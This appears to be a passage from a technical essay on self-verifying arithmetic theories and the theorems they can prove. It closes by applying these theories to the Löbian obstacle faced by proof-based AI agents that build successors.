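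2. If p were at most n, it would divide n!. It would then divide both n! and n!+1, and so it would divide their difference, 1, which is impossible.
3. So p is larger than n, and as a divisor of n!+1 it is no larger than n!+1.

The proof begins by assuming that n!+1 exists, and no later step uses a larger number. PA does not need this assumption because it proves that n!+1 exists for every n. In {0,…,5}, n!+1 exists only when n is 0, 1 or 2, so the theorem does not apply to larger n. For example, it does not imply that there is a prime larger than 3, although 5 is one.

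The new version therefore depends on how large a number the proof uses, though the usual statement does not. Bertrand's postulate states that for every n from 1 upwards there is a prime larger than n and no larger than 2n, so its restricted form needs only 2n to exist. If the greatest number were a million, Euclid's version would apply only up to n=9, since 10! is more than three million, while Bertrand's would apply up to n=500,000. Boucher's first-order theory can prove the postulate, according to *A Natural First-Order System of Arithmetic Which Proves Its Own Consistency*.

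### A proof that needs repair

Some textbook proofs use numbers much larger than any in the theorem. Euclid's lemma, for example, states that if a prime p divides x·y, then p divides x or p divides y. In the usual proof, we suppose that p does not divide x and find numbers a and b with a·p=b·x+1. We then multiply by y:

a·p·y = b·x·y + y.

Since p divides the left side and the first term on the right, it divides y. But a proof in F cannot assume that these products exist. For example, if p=7, x=5 and y=14, then x·y=70. The first equation is 3×7=4×5+1, and multiplying it by 14 gives 294=280+14. In the model {0,…,70}, neither 294 nor 280 exists.

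Boucher found another proof, which he describes as "not pretty". He begins with a weaker lemma: if k divides x·y, k and y have no common factor above 1, and k·x exists, then k divides x. To prove it, divide k by y, leaving a remainder r, so that k=q·y+r. Multiplying by x gives

k·x = q·y·x + r·x,

in which no term is larger than k·x. Since k divides k·x and q·y·x, it also divides r·x. Now divide y by r in the same way, and continue until the remainder is 1. Then k divides 1·x, which is x.

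The full lemma follows without the condition that k·x exists. If x is 0, p divides it. Otherwise, there are two cases.

- If p is at most x, then p·y exists, because it is no larger than x·y. If p does not divide x, the weaker lemma shows that p divides y.
- If p is larger than x, write p=q·x+r with r smaller than x, and let a be the number for which p·a=x·y. Then p·a=q·x·a+r·a, so x divides r·a. Since p is prime and larger than x, the numbers x and r have no common factor above 1. The product x·a exists, because it is smaller than p·a unless a is 0. By the weaker lemma, x divides a. So a=x·v for some v, and cancelling x from p·x·v=x·y gives p·v=y.

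With the same numbers, 7=1×5+2 and a=10, so the equation p·a=q·x·a+r·a becomes 70=50+20. Since 5 divides 20, it divides 10, so v=2 and 14=7×2. No step uses a number above 70.

Boucher then proves that every number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from their order. The theorem needs no extra assumption, because the factors of n and their partial products are all at most n.

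He could not remove the existence assumption from every theorem. Bézout's identity states that the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers a and b is the difference between a multiple of a and a multiple of b. F proves the identity for any a and b that have a least common multiple. Without such a condition, the identity can fail. In {0,…,7}, for example, the greatest common divisor of 5 and 7 is 1, but the only multiples of 5 are 0 and 5, the only multiples of 7 are 0 and 7, and no two of these numbers differ by 1.

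### Remainders and quadratic reciprocity

Arithmetic with remainders suits F because the remainder on division by n is always smaller than n. To find the remainder of 7+8 on division by 10, we would normally calculate 15 first. But 15 may not exist in F, so Boucher subtracts instead: 8−(10−7)=5. To multiply 7 by 8, he starts from 0 and adds 8 seven times in this way, getting 8, 6, 4, 2, 0, 8 and finally 6, which is the remainder of 56. He defines powers by repeating this multiplication. F proves that all these operations are total.

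Several classical theorems then need no extra assumption about existence. By Fermat's little theorem, if p is prime and does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p. For p=101 and a=2, the power has 31 digits, but the calculation in F uses no number above 101. By Wilson's theorem, (p−1)! leaves remainder p−1 on division by p for every prime p. For p=7, the factorial is 720, and the running products have remainders 1, 2, 6, 3, 1 and 6.

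The most advanced theorem in Boucher's manuscript is Gauss's law of quadratic reciprocity. A number q is a *quadratic residue* of a prime p if p does not divide q and some square leaves the same remainder as q when divided by p. The law concerns two different odd primes. If at least one of them leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, then either each is a residue of the other or neither is. If both leave remainder 3, exactly one is a residue of the other. For example, 5 and 11 are residues of each other, while 7 is a residue of 3 but 3 is not a residue of 7.

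The proof needs quotients as well as remainders, so Boucher also defines the quotient of a·b by n without using a·b. He counts how often the running sum reaches or passes n. In the calculation of 7 times 8 modulo 10, this happens five times, and 5 is the quotient of 56 by 10. The final theorem does not assume that any number larger than the two primes exists.

F is neither stronger nor weaker than Robinson arithmetic, Q, which has the Successor Axiom but does not even prove that addition is commutative. Boucher says that in practice F yields more of standard arithmetic, and his proofs support this. They also show that each textbook proof has to be checked for numbers that may not exist, and that some proofs need a new argument.

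### Theorems that arrive by import

In *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*, Willard (2018) stresses that all his self-verifying theories since 1993 prove counterparts of every Π1 theorem of PA. He argues that a theory without these theorems would have little practical value even if it proved its own consistency.

The original proof in PA can use any lemma that PA proves, including lemmas about arbitrarily large numbers. ISREF(PA) inherits only the conclusion of that proof and any lemmas that are also Π1⁻ sentences.

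Fermat's last theorem shows what the import achieves. It states that xⁿ+yⁿ=zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. ISREF(A) has no symbol for powers, but it does have the n-th root, rounded down. A positive number c is an exact n-th power if its rounded n-th root is larger than that of c−1. The rounded cube roots of 7, 8 and 9 are 1, 2 and 2, so 8 is a cube and 9 is not. The theorem becomes this Π1⁻ sentence:

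for all positive a, b and c and every n above 2, if a, b and c are exact n-th powers, then c−a≠b.

ISREF(PA) can import this sentence if PA proves the theorem. Andrew Wiles's proof uses concepts that go well beyond PA. In the 2011 discussion that Baez started, Richard Elwes reported that the logician Angus Macintyre claimed PA can prove the central result about elliptic curves on which Wiles's proof relies. Macintyre planned to show how to formalise the main objects and steps, not the whole proof. We can avoid the question by choosing a stronger theory for A, such as set theory. ISREF(A) then includes Fermat's last theorem, but its consistency depends on that of set theory.

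The translated sentence does not imply that any power exists. In {0,…,100}, the only cubes above 0 are 1, 8, 27 and 64, so the sentence does not apply to 5³+6³. Willard notes that theories like his are too weak to prove that a Π1 sentence is equivalent to its translation. The translation loses nothing for particular numbers, because ISREF(A) has a constant for every ordinary number and can prove that 5³, 6³ and their sum exist. But a general argument that begins "take any x and consider x³" has to assume that x³ exists.

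For each bounded formula, the statement that induction for that formula works up to every number x is a Π1⁻ sentence. PA proves all these sentences, so ISREF(PA) imports them and can use the induction to prove further theorems.

The number of theorems a self-verifying theory imports depends on A, so it does not measure how much mathematics follows from the theory's other axioms. Someone who doubts A has the same reason to doubt the imported theorems. Boucher proves fewer theorems, but a reader can follow each proof from the axioms of F without trusting PA.

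### What is lost

The most obvious loss is the free use of operations. In ISREF(A), F and H<ω, one cannot assume that x+1 always exists, and in IS(A) one cannot assume that x² does. Willard concedes that such theories are "clearly awkward" in some serious respects, but replies that practical problems do not require short proofs that enormous numbers, such as 2^(2^100), exist. In principle ISREF(A) has a constant for this number, but the constant would have more than 10³⁰ binary digits.

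Whether a theory can prove that there are infinitely many primes depends on whether it has total addition. ISREF(PA) cannot prove the usual statement, because the axioms used in any one proof all hold in some finite model {0,…,i}, which has a largest prime. IS(PA) can prove it, using Bertrand's postulate, which it imports in the form "if m=2n and n is at least 1, there is a prime larger than n and no larger than m". Since addition is total, 2n exists for every n, and so does the prime.

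Willard's 2018 paper gives the general reason. In a language with a symbol for addition, the statement "for all x and y there is a z with z−x=y" is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, because we can add the bound z≤x+y. The corresponding statement for division, "for all y and all positive x there is a z with z/x=y", has no such equivalent, because z may have to be as large as x·y and the language has no symbol for multiplication. A theory with total addition can therefore recover an existence theorem if a sum of the given numbers bounds the number that must exist. Bertrand's postulate provides such a bound for primes, but the bound from Euclid's argument, n!+1, is too large.

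Proofs that a computation always finishes are harder to recover. In a first-order theory, a program halts on every input if for every x there is a number y that codes a complete record of the run on x. Under ordinary codings, y is larger than x. ISREF(A) cannot prove such a statement even for a program that only tests whether x is prime, because in a finite model the record for the greatest number has no code. It can prove that the program halts on a particular input, if it does. If A proves that the answer is correct whenever a run finishes, ISREF(A) can prove this too.

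F avoids part of this difficulty because it can represent a sequence of numbers as a relation, without coding it as a single number. Boucher uses this to prove that multiplication with remainders always gives a result. The sequence in the proof has no more steps than the available numbers can count, and each entry is smaller than n.

### Keeping growth instead

Elementary arithmetic (EA), by contrast, proves that exponentiation is total. It can therefore prove that n!+1 always exists and derive Euclid's theorem in its usual form, but it cannot prove even the consistency of Q.

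Baez's discussion includes a theorem that depends on this growth: for every n, some positive number N is divisible by every number from 1 to n. The smallest such N is 232,792,560 for n=20, and it grows roughly like eⁿ. PA proves the theorem by induction, and EA can prove it too. IΔ₀, which lacks exponentiation, cannot, because whenever it proves that a number with some property exists for every n, some polynomial in n bounds the smallest such number, and no polynomial bounds the smallest N. David Speyer, who raised the example, had already proved several standard facts in IΔ₀, including that every number is even or odd and that the least common multiple of a and b divides every other common multiple.

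EA can prove much more number theory. Jeremy Avigad's survey *Number Theory and Elementary Arithmetic* covers two deep theorems about primes that EA can prove. The prime number theorem gives the approximate number of primes up to n, and Dirichlet's theorem states that the sequence a, a+d, a+2d, … contains infinitely many primes whenever a and d have no common factor. Harvey Friedman conjectured that EA proves every theorem published in the *Annals of Mathematics* whose statement involves only finite objects, including Fermat's last theorem.

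By Pakhomov's conservation result, his higher-order set theory H proves every Π1 theorem of EA, stated with relations in place of functions. If Friedman is right that EA proves Fermat's last theorem, this self-verifying theory could also prove it, without an importing schema.

Whether IΔ₀ proves that there are infinitely many primes is a long-standing open problem, even though it has total multiplication and so its numbers grow faster than those of IS(PA). IS(PA) proves this easily because it imports the difficult results from PA.

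The table shows how the main theorems change. PA proves the surviving forms of these theorems that come from F, so ISREF(PA) also proves those that are Π1⁻ sentences.

| Theorem | Usual form | Surviving form | Theory that proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commutative law of addition | x+y=y+x | If x+y=z, then y+x=z | F |
| 2+2=4 | 2+2=4 | If 4 exists, then 2+2=4 | F; ISREF(A) and H<ω prove the usual form |
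| Infinity of primes | For every n there is a larger prime | If n!+1 exists, there is a prime above n and up to n!+1 | F; IS(PA) and EA prove the usual form |
| Bertrand's postulate | For n≥1 there is a prime above n and up to 2n | The same, if 2n exists | Boucher's first-order theory; IS(PA) proves the usual form |
| Euclid's lemma | A prime that divides x·y divides x or y | The same, if x·y exists | F |
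| Bézout's identity | The greatest common divisor of a and b is a difference of their multiples | The same, if their least common multiple exists | F |
| Unique factorisation | Every n>1 is a product of primes in one way | Unchanged | F |
| Fermat's little theorem | a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p | Repeated multiplication with remainders gives 1 | F |
| Quadratic reciprocity | Gauss's law for two odd primes | Unchanged, with squares calculated by remainders | F |
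| Fermat's last theorem | xⁿ+yⁿ≠zⁿ for n>2 | If a, b and c are exact n-th powers and n>2, then c−a≠b | ISREF(A), if A proves the theorem |

### Real numbers

The usual definitions of analysis require many numbers to exist. For example, a sequence converges if for every precision there is a point after which all its terms are that close to the limit. If there is a greatest number, there may be a finest precision the theory can express, and the required point in the sequence may not exist.

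Willard's 2006 paper on real-valued arithmetic deals with floating-point numbers, which computers use to approximate real numbers. He shows that axiom systems for this arithmetic can verify their own consistency, for proofs without the cut rule, in a stronger sense than is possible for whole numbers. Rounding makes this stronger result possible by keeping products short, as in the rounded multiplication that his tableau theories can treat as total.

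Rounding also breaks some of the usual laws, including the associativity of multiplication. If we keep two digits and drop the rest, 1.5×1.5 is 2.2, and multiplying this by 4 gives 8.8. But 1.5×4 is 6.0, and 1.5×6.0 is 9.0. This arithmetic therefore describes numerical calculation better than the real numbers of a calculus textbook.

Q recovers more of that calculus indirectly, by interpreting other theories on a definable cut. These theories can define real numbers and continuous functions, prove the intermediate value theorem and develop a basic theory of the Riemann integral. Ferreira and Ferreira discuss this work in their survey of Q. The theorems hold only for the numbers in the cut, and they must not depend on total exponentiation, which Q cannot interpret.

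ISREF(A), F and H<ω do not interpret Q, so they cannot obtain analysis through it. IS(PA) does interpret Q, because Solovay's method of shortening cuts gives a cut on which Q holds. IS(PA) therefore interprets all the analysis that Q does, while still proving its own tableau consistency.

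## What self-verification gives an agent that relies on its own proofs

Suppose a program may take an action only after proving that the action is safe, and it considers building a second program, with the same proof system, to take over part of its work. The first program has to decide whether to rely on proofs it has not yet seen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). The obstacle is Löb's theorem, which prevents the first program from proving that whatever the second one proves is true.

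Löb's theorem does not apply to self-verifying theories, so they offer a partial way round the obstacle. They help with claims that have an explicit limit, such as "no harm in the first million steps", but not with every claim of the form "no harm at any step".

### The Löbian obstacle

We call the first program the agent and the second its successor. Both reason in the theory T. Do(b) means "the successor takes action b", and Safe(b) means "action b is safe". As before, □A means that some number codes a proof of A from T.

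1. The agent can read the successor's program, which allows an action only after a proof that it is safe. So T proves Do(b) → □Safe(b).
2. The agent may build the successor only if it can prove that the result is safe. It needs Do(b) → Safe(b) for every action b that the successor might take.
3. To get from line 1 to line 2, it needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b), which is the reflection principle for Safe(b).
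4. By Löb's theorem, if T satisfies the derivability conditions, it proves line 3 only when it already proves Safe(b).

The agent would therefore have to prove in advance that each possible action is safe. This defeats the purpose of a successor that can find actions its builder has not thought of. The successor would also consider and reject harmful actions. If T proved line 3 for one of these, T would also prove that action safe.

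This problem arises when an agent has to accept its successor's proofs before seeing them. An agent that can simulate its successor avoids the problem, because it can see which actions the successor takes and examine the proofs.

Weaver's *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) describes two cases in which the same difficulty arises without the agent delegating any action. In the first, an assistant only searches for proofs and reports that it has proved A. The agent knows that the assistant reasons correctly in T, but it still has to fetch the proof and check every line. In the second, the agent has a short argument that a proof of A exists, but the proof is too long to write out. A new rule solves both cases by letting □A permit any action that A would permit.

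The new rule does not help in Weaver's other two cases. In one, the agent may prove that T proves A(n) for every n, without being able to prove "for every n, A(n)". In the other, it may prove "A or □A", which seems as good as A, without being able to prove either half.

### Why consistency is not enough

Neither Willard nor Weaver tests a self-verifying theory in this role. The derivations from here to the discussion of new axioms are not Willard's, though they apply his theorems to the agent's problem.

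Willard's 2005 theory is the best test of what consistency alone provides, because by its axiom a Π1 sentence and its negation can't both have Tab-1 proofs. If "b is safe" is a Π1 sentence and the successor proves it, the agent can conclude that there is no proof that b is unsafe. But b could be unsafe even if no such proof exists.

For some goals, whatever theory is used, the agent could not conclude from the successor's consistency that the task will be done. Suppose the successor reasons in PA plus the axiom ¬Con(PA), and its task is to find a proof of 0=1 in PA. Its theory proves that the search will succeed. If PA is consistent, so is the successor's theory, but the search never ends.

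Consistency is more useful for a claim N of the form "no harm at any step", provided that a bounded search can check each step. If harm occurs at step n, Robinson arithmetic proves that it does and so refutes N. A consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic therefore proves N only if N is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves Con(PA) → (□N → N), but it does not prove Con(PA).

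A self-verifying theory has the opposite problem. It proves its own consistency, but it cannot always carry out the argument, which needs a number larger than n to code the check of step n. If there is a greatest number and the harm occurs close to it, the check has no code. In theories with total addition, codes can still be missing if they are much larger than n. Willard's Theorem 7.2, which excludes full reflection for Π1⁻ sentences, shows that no other argument could avoid this problem in every case.

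### Tangibility reflection for two goals

ISREF(A) has a tangibility reflection principle as well as a consistency sentence. By this principle, if ISREF(A) proves a sentence, the sentence holds when its "for all" quantifiers are bounded by any tangible number. A number x is tangible if x < v−1 for some v. Let P(n) be a bounded formula that means "the task is done at step n", and let H(n) be one that means "no harm occurs at step n".

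The goal "for some n, P(n)" is a Σ1⁻ sentence, and ISREF(A) has full reflection for such sentences. Line 3 of the obstacle is therefore available, and the agent can prove that if the successor starts a plan, the plan will achieve the goal. The agent does not need to know beforehand whether the plan works. If the successor can choose from finitely many plans, the agent uses one instance of the reflection principle for each. If the number of plans is unlimited, it needs the version with parameters.

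The goal N, "for every n, H(n)", is a Π1⁻ sentence, so the agent gets H(n) only for tangible n. But it can show that any explicit number is tangible. For a million steps, take v = 1,000,002. ISREF(A) has a constant for this number and proves that 1,000,000 < 1,000,002−1. It therefore proves:

if □N, then no harm occurs at any step up to 1,000,000.

The derivation is the same for every choice of H, and the agent does not have to check any of the million steps.

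PA has no such general argument. Let B be the claim that no harm occurs up to step 1,000,000.

- If B is true, PA can prove □N → B, but it can also prove B directly by checking the steps.
- If B is false, PA refutes it. If PA also proved □N → B, it would prove that N is unprovable. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so PA would thereby prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

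So if PA is consistent, it proves the implication exactly when B is true, and an agent that reasons in PA cannot use the implication to avoid finding out whether B is true. An agent that reasons in ISREF(A) has the implication available whether or not B is true.

Theories with total addition give similar results for tableau proofs. In ISλ(A) with λ=3/4, a number x is tangible if x⁵ is below some number. To cover a million steps, the agent needs a number above 10³⁰, which has only 100 binary digits. Willard also states a "root-diluted" reflection principle for Tab-1 proofs, which may reuse Π1 and Σ1 lemmas. If θ is a Σ1 formula and such a proof establishes "for every u, θ(u)", then for every number x, θ(u) holds for each u below √x. To cover a million steps, x must be a little over a trillion. The principle also applies to goals such as "after every step there is a later step at which the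 system saves its data", because the part after "every step" is Σ1.

These examples treat "harm at step n" as a fact that one can check from the number n alone. Whether harm occurs usually depends on what happened earlier, so the theory needs a number that codes the whole record of the run. If each step takes 100 binary digits to record, a record of a million steps has 100 million. To cover all such records, the agent needs a constant of about that length, which takes up at least 12.5 megabytes. A computer can handle a constant of this size. But if the system receives one unpredictable binary input at each step, there are 2^1,000,000 possible runs, which is too many to check one by one.

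### Chains of successors

A successor may build its own successor. Whether the argument works again then depends on what each program must prove before it acts.

The condition "no harm up to step 1,000,000", counted from a common start, is a bounded sentence, so tangibility reflection leaves it unchanged. The agent can prove that if its successor proves the condition, the condition is true. The successor can reason in the same way about a third program, and so on. With the parametrised principle, each program can also choose its own limit m, and its builder can prove that whenever the program proves "no harm up to m", the statement is true.

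If the condition is "no harm at any step", the conclusion weakens slightly each time an agent builds a successor. Let Nₖ be the claim that no harm occurs at any step n for which n+2k exists. N₀ is the full claim N. A number n is tangible exactly when n+2 exists, so if ISREF(A) proves N₀, reflection gives N₁, and likewise a proof of N₁ gives N₂. An agent whose condition is N₃ can therefore build a successor that must prove N₂. That successor can build one that must prove N₁, and the next can build one that must prove N₀. A program with condition N₀ cannot approve another program with the same condition by this method.

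The loss is tiny, since even N₁₀₀₀ covers every step except possibly the last 2,000. For a particular k, ISREF(A) proves that 1,000,000+2k exists, so Nₖ still rules out harm in the first million steps. But the builder must choose the length of the chain in advance.

### Proofs that long computations exist

Tangibility reflection is of little use if the successor cannot prove the claims the agent would like to accept. Proving in ISREF(A) that a long computation finishes is difficult, because the proof has to contain a constant at least as large as the code of some finished run.

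This follows from the finite-model argument. If i is the largest constant in the proof, the conclusion is true in {0,…,i}, so some number up to i codes a finished run.

This makes full reflection for Σ1⁻ sentences less impressive than it appears. If the successor proves that the task is done at some step, its proof contains a number at least as large as the first such step. The agent could itself search up to that number, although the search might take much longer than the proof.

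Weaver's formal treatment of delegation assumes that the agent can prove its successor will act. In ISREF(A), that proof needs a constant at least as large as the code of a run in which the successor acts. If A proves the conditional claim that the task is done in every finished run, the agent can still prove it too, because the claim is a Π1⁻ sentence and ISREF(A) can import it. But the claim would also hold if no run ever finished.

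The same limitation affects Weaver's other cases.

- In ISREF(A), a short argument cannot show that a very long proof exists. "Some number codes a proof of A" is a Σ1⁻ sentence, so its own proof must contain a constant at least as large as the code of a proof of A. The second of Weaver's cases therefore never arises. The same is true of tableau proofs in IS(A), because the values on a branch stay below the code of the proof.
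- If "A or □A" is provable and A is a Σ1⁻ sentence, the agent can derive A, because □A implies A.
- Suppose A(n) is a bounded formula. The version of ISREF(A) with parameters proves that if every A(n) is provable, then A(n) holds for every n. But it never proves that every A(n) is provable. If there is a greatest number, a proof of the instance for that number would contain its constant and so have an even larger code, which does not exist.

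Weaver's two cases involving proofs of provability thus cause no trouble for ISREF(A), but mainly because it cannot prove the statements that lead to them. An agent that reasons in PA would have the short argument that a long proof exists but be unable to use it, while one that reasons in ISREF(A) would not have the argument.

### New axioms

An agent that learns may want to add axioms to its theory. The self-referring axioms of ISREF(A) concern only proofs from the original axioms, so they do not directly cover the larger theory.

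The gap is small if the new axiom φ is a Π1⁻ sentence, such as a law stated for all numbers. Its negation is then equivalent to a Σ1⁻ sentence. ISREF(A) has full reflection for Σ1⁻ sentences, so it proves that if ¬φ is provable, then ¬φ is true. Since the enlarged theory has φ as an axiom, it proves that no number codes a proof of ¬φ from the old axioms.

This is almost a proof of its own consistency. Any proof of 0=1 from the old axioms and φ can be rewritten as a proof of ¬φ from the old axioms alone. But the rewritten proof is longer and may have no code, so the enlarged theory rules out a proof of 0=1 only if the rewritten proof also has a code.

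The gap is much larger for an axiom saying that every number has a successor, which an agent might want for reasoning about long computations. By Solovay's theorem, a theory enlarged with this axiom cannot prove its own Hilbert-style consistency.

The agent could instead construct a new theory, ISREF(A+φ), whose self-referring axioms cover all its own proofs. Willard's finite-model argument shows that this theory is consistent if A+φ is regularly consistent. But the old theory's self-referring axioms don't cover proofs from the new one, so an agent that reasons in ISREF(A) has no general justification for building a successor that reasons in ISREF(A+φ), even if φ is true. Self-improvement often requires this kind of change.

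### Willard's thinking beings

In his 2001 paper on these theories, Willard asks how human beings find the energy and desire to think and prove theorems, given that no conventional axiom system can confidently assume its own consistency. His partial answer, which puts the tangibility reflection principle in ordinary words, is that a "Thinking Being" can assume that whatever it proves is valid for numbers of reasonable size. He also wonders whether ISTR(A), which can form unions of finite sets without restriction, helps explain why people seem to have an instinctive sense of their own consistency.

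In the 2013 paper, Willard extends the idea to machines. He expects that as computers become more powerful, people will ask how a computer can have some limited confidence in its own consistency. He suggests that software engineers could choose a self-verifying theory to suit their application, and he describes finitely axiomatized theories for this purpose. In these theories, a single sentence replaces the infinite importing schema, stating roughly that every Π1 theorem of A passes a certain numerical test. For each Π1 sentence, PA can prove that the sentence is true exactly when it passes the test.

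However, the finite theory may be unable to prove this equivalence. If A proves that an action is safe, the theory proves that the code of "the action is safe" passes the test, but it may not prove that the action is safe. Willard's remedy is to include several tests and whatever other true axioms the application needs. If an agent may act only when the theory proves that the action is safe, the programmer would have to choose these axioms carefully or change the rule for action.

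In the 2011 paper, Willard doubts that any one isolated theory, even a self-verifying one, could capture human thought. He pictures people thinking by trial and error, moving among many axiom systems, some consistent and some not, and over time spending more of their effort on the consistent ones.

Willard presents these remarks as speculation, and he offers no psychological evidence that people need an assurance of consistency before they are willing to think. An axiom that asserts consistency would not help the trial-and-error process choose between systems, because an inconsistent system can have the same axiom. To rule out inconsistent systems, the process would have to find their contradictions.

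Willard's theories have had little influence on work on the Löbian obstacle. In one online discussion of self-modifying programs, a participant mentioned them only to explain that he was not trying to avoid Löb's theorem by restricting a system's expressive power. The restriction has a real cost, but "expressive power" is an imprecise term for what is lost. ISREF(A) mainly gives up the ability to prove that large numbers exist, not the ability to express facts about them.

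### Changing the proof system or the rule for action

The simplest way to keep ordinary arithmetic is to give the successor a weaker theory than its builder uses. An agent whose theory includes the reflection principle for PA can approve a successor that reasons in PA. But that successor must give its own successor a still weaker theory, so each generation can prove fewer theorems than the last.

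Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid this loss. The first uses an endless series of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each of which has axioms stating that the theorems of the next are true. Without a further restriction, the series is inconsistent, because T₀ can prove that raising every index by one turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁, and so would obtain reflection for itself. Tₙ may therefore rely on the next theory only if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF set theory. Each theory can verify this condition for any particular number but cannot prove it for all numbers. The drawback is that T₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent. ISREF(PA) has no such false theorem if PA is consistent.

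The second construction uses one theory with a constant κ, whose value the theory does not specify. Its new axiom states that if κ is above 0 and φ is provable, then φ holds with κ−1 in place of κ. This resembles the self-referring axioms of ISREF(A), which also rely on a "−1" for consistency. In both theories, a builder can accept slightly less than its successor proves. Unlike ISREF(A), this theory leaves the value of κ open, so it never proves that κ has reached 0.

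Weaver changes both the theory and the rule for action. He adds a predicate for "assertible", meaning that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. One axiom states that if A holds, then A is assertible. Others let the predicate distribute over "and", "or" and "for all", and over implications in one direction. He leaves out the converse of the first axiom, that if A is assertible, then A holds, and he does not assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

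These omissions prevent a paradox. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L held, it would be assertible by the first axiom and also not assertible, so L is false. It follows that L is not *un*assertible, but to conclude that L is assertible, we would need the law of excluded middle or something like it. If we added the principle that assertible sentences hold, L would not be assertible, because it is false. But L is equivalent to "L is not assertible", so it would also be true.

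Weaver starts from a theory S that contains PA and adds the assertibility predicate, its axioms, and an axiom that all of these axioms are assertible. The resulting theory proves that all its theorems are assertible. The proof goes through a derivation line by line and shows that the rules preserve assertibility. The theory also proves that its own consistency is assertible, but it does not prove that it is consistent.

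Under Weaver's new rule for action, an agent that may take an action given A may also take it given "A is assertible". This settles all four of his cases. For instance, if the agent proves that every A(n) is provable, then every A(n) is assertible, and so is "for every n, A(n)". Unlike ISREF(A), Weaver's theory can prove interesting statements of this kind, because it keeps all the arithmetic of PA.

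The new rule is safe only if S is sound, meaning that its axioms are true. Weaver proves that the enlarged theory then never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. He also shows by example that consistency is not enough. If S is PA plus ¬Con(PA), the enlarged theory is consistent whenever PA is, but it proves that 0=1 is assertible. Since 0=1 implies everything, it also proves that "b is safe" is assertible for every action b, so the new rule would permit every action. By contrast, ISREF(PA) requires only that PA be consistent.

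Weaver does not think the new rule solves the problem of a successor that acts, where the agent has to endorse in advance every judgement the successor might make. One option is to let the successor search for proofs but not act. If it has to act, Weaver uses constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each exactly 1 larger than the next. The first agent needs a proof that the goal is assertibly assertible, and so on, with κ₁ layers of assertibility. The second needs one layer fewer, which allows the first to approve it. Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease by 1 forever, but any finite part of the series has a solution, so the axioms are consistent. Weaver calls this solution nonstandard and doubts that a standard one exists unless someone changes the problem. In ISREF(A), the chain of conditions N₃, N₂, N₁, N₀ also loses one layer at each step, but it uses ordinary numbers and ends.

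*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an essay from 2021, argues that there is no obstacle to remove. An agent's formulas have no meaning until something connects them to its surroundings, and no proof can guarantee that this connection is right. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling can reason correctly from its rules and still be wrong about the game. According to the essay, every agent must therefore believe, outside its formal logic, that its proofs lead to true conclusions. It can extend this belief to another agent's proofs and revise it based on experience.

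A critic of the essay asked how such an agent would differ from the one that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described. If the outside belief affects what the agent does, we can write it as an axiom. Adding an axiom that the logic L is sound gives a stronger logic L′, which justifies trusting L but not L′. If the axiom also covers itself, the resulting theory includes a statement of its own soundness, and the critic wrote that such a theory "had better be too weak" for Gödel's theorems to apply. The author replied that both agents could hold the outside belief but accept only proofs in L from each other. The critic thought this restated the obstacle, because the agents would still use a logic that they could not endorse.

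Willard explored the critic's second option. By his Theorem 7.2, weakness alone is not enough to make that option work, and a theory that proves the Π1⁻ theorems of PA is limited to something like tangibility reflection.

The essay is right that a proof about a formal model does not guarantee safety in the world, and this is true whatever theory a proof-based agent uses. But the agent may also be unable to approve a successor, and believing that its model is accurate does not by itself solve that problem.

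In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport study agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility, rather than agents that need a proof that an action meets a fixed standard. Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. They ask when an agent's properties "tile", meaning that the agent keeps them over time. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would preserve their properties. Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy in advance instead of reconsidering it after each observation.

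An agent of this kind does not need the reflection principle. It can build a successor because it expects good results, even if it cannot prove that every conclusion the successor reaches will be true. It can also keep ordinary arithmetic, including the Successor Axiom. But it accepts some risk that the successor will make a mistake, which acting only on proofs was supposed to exclude.
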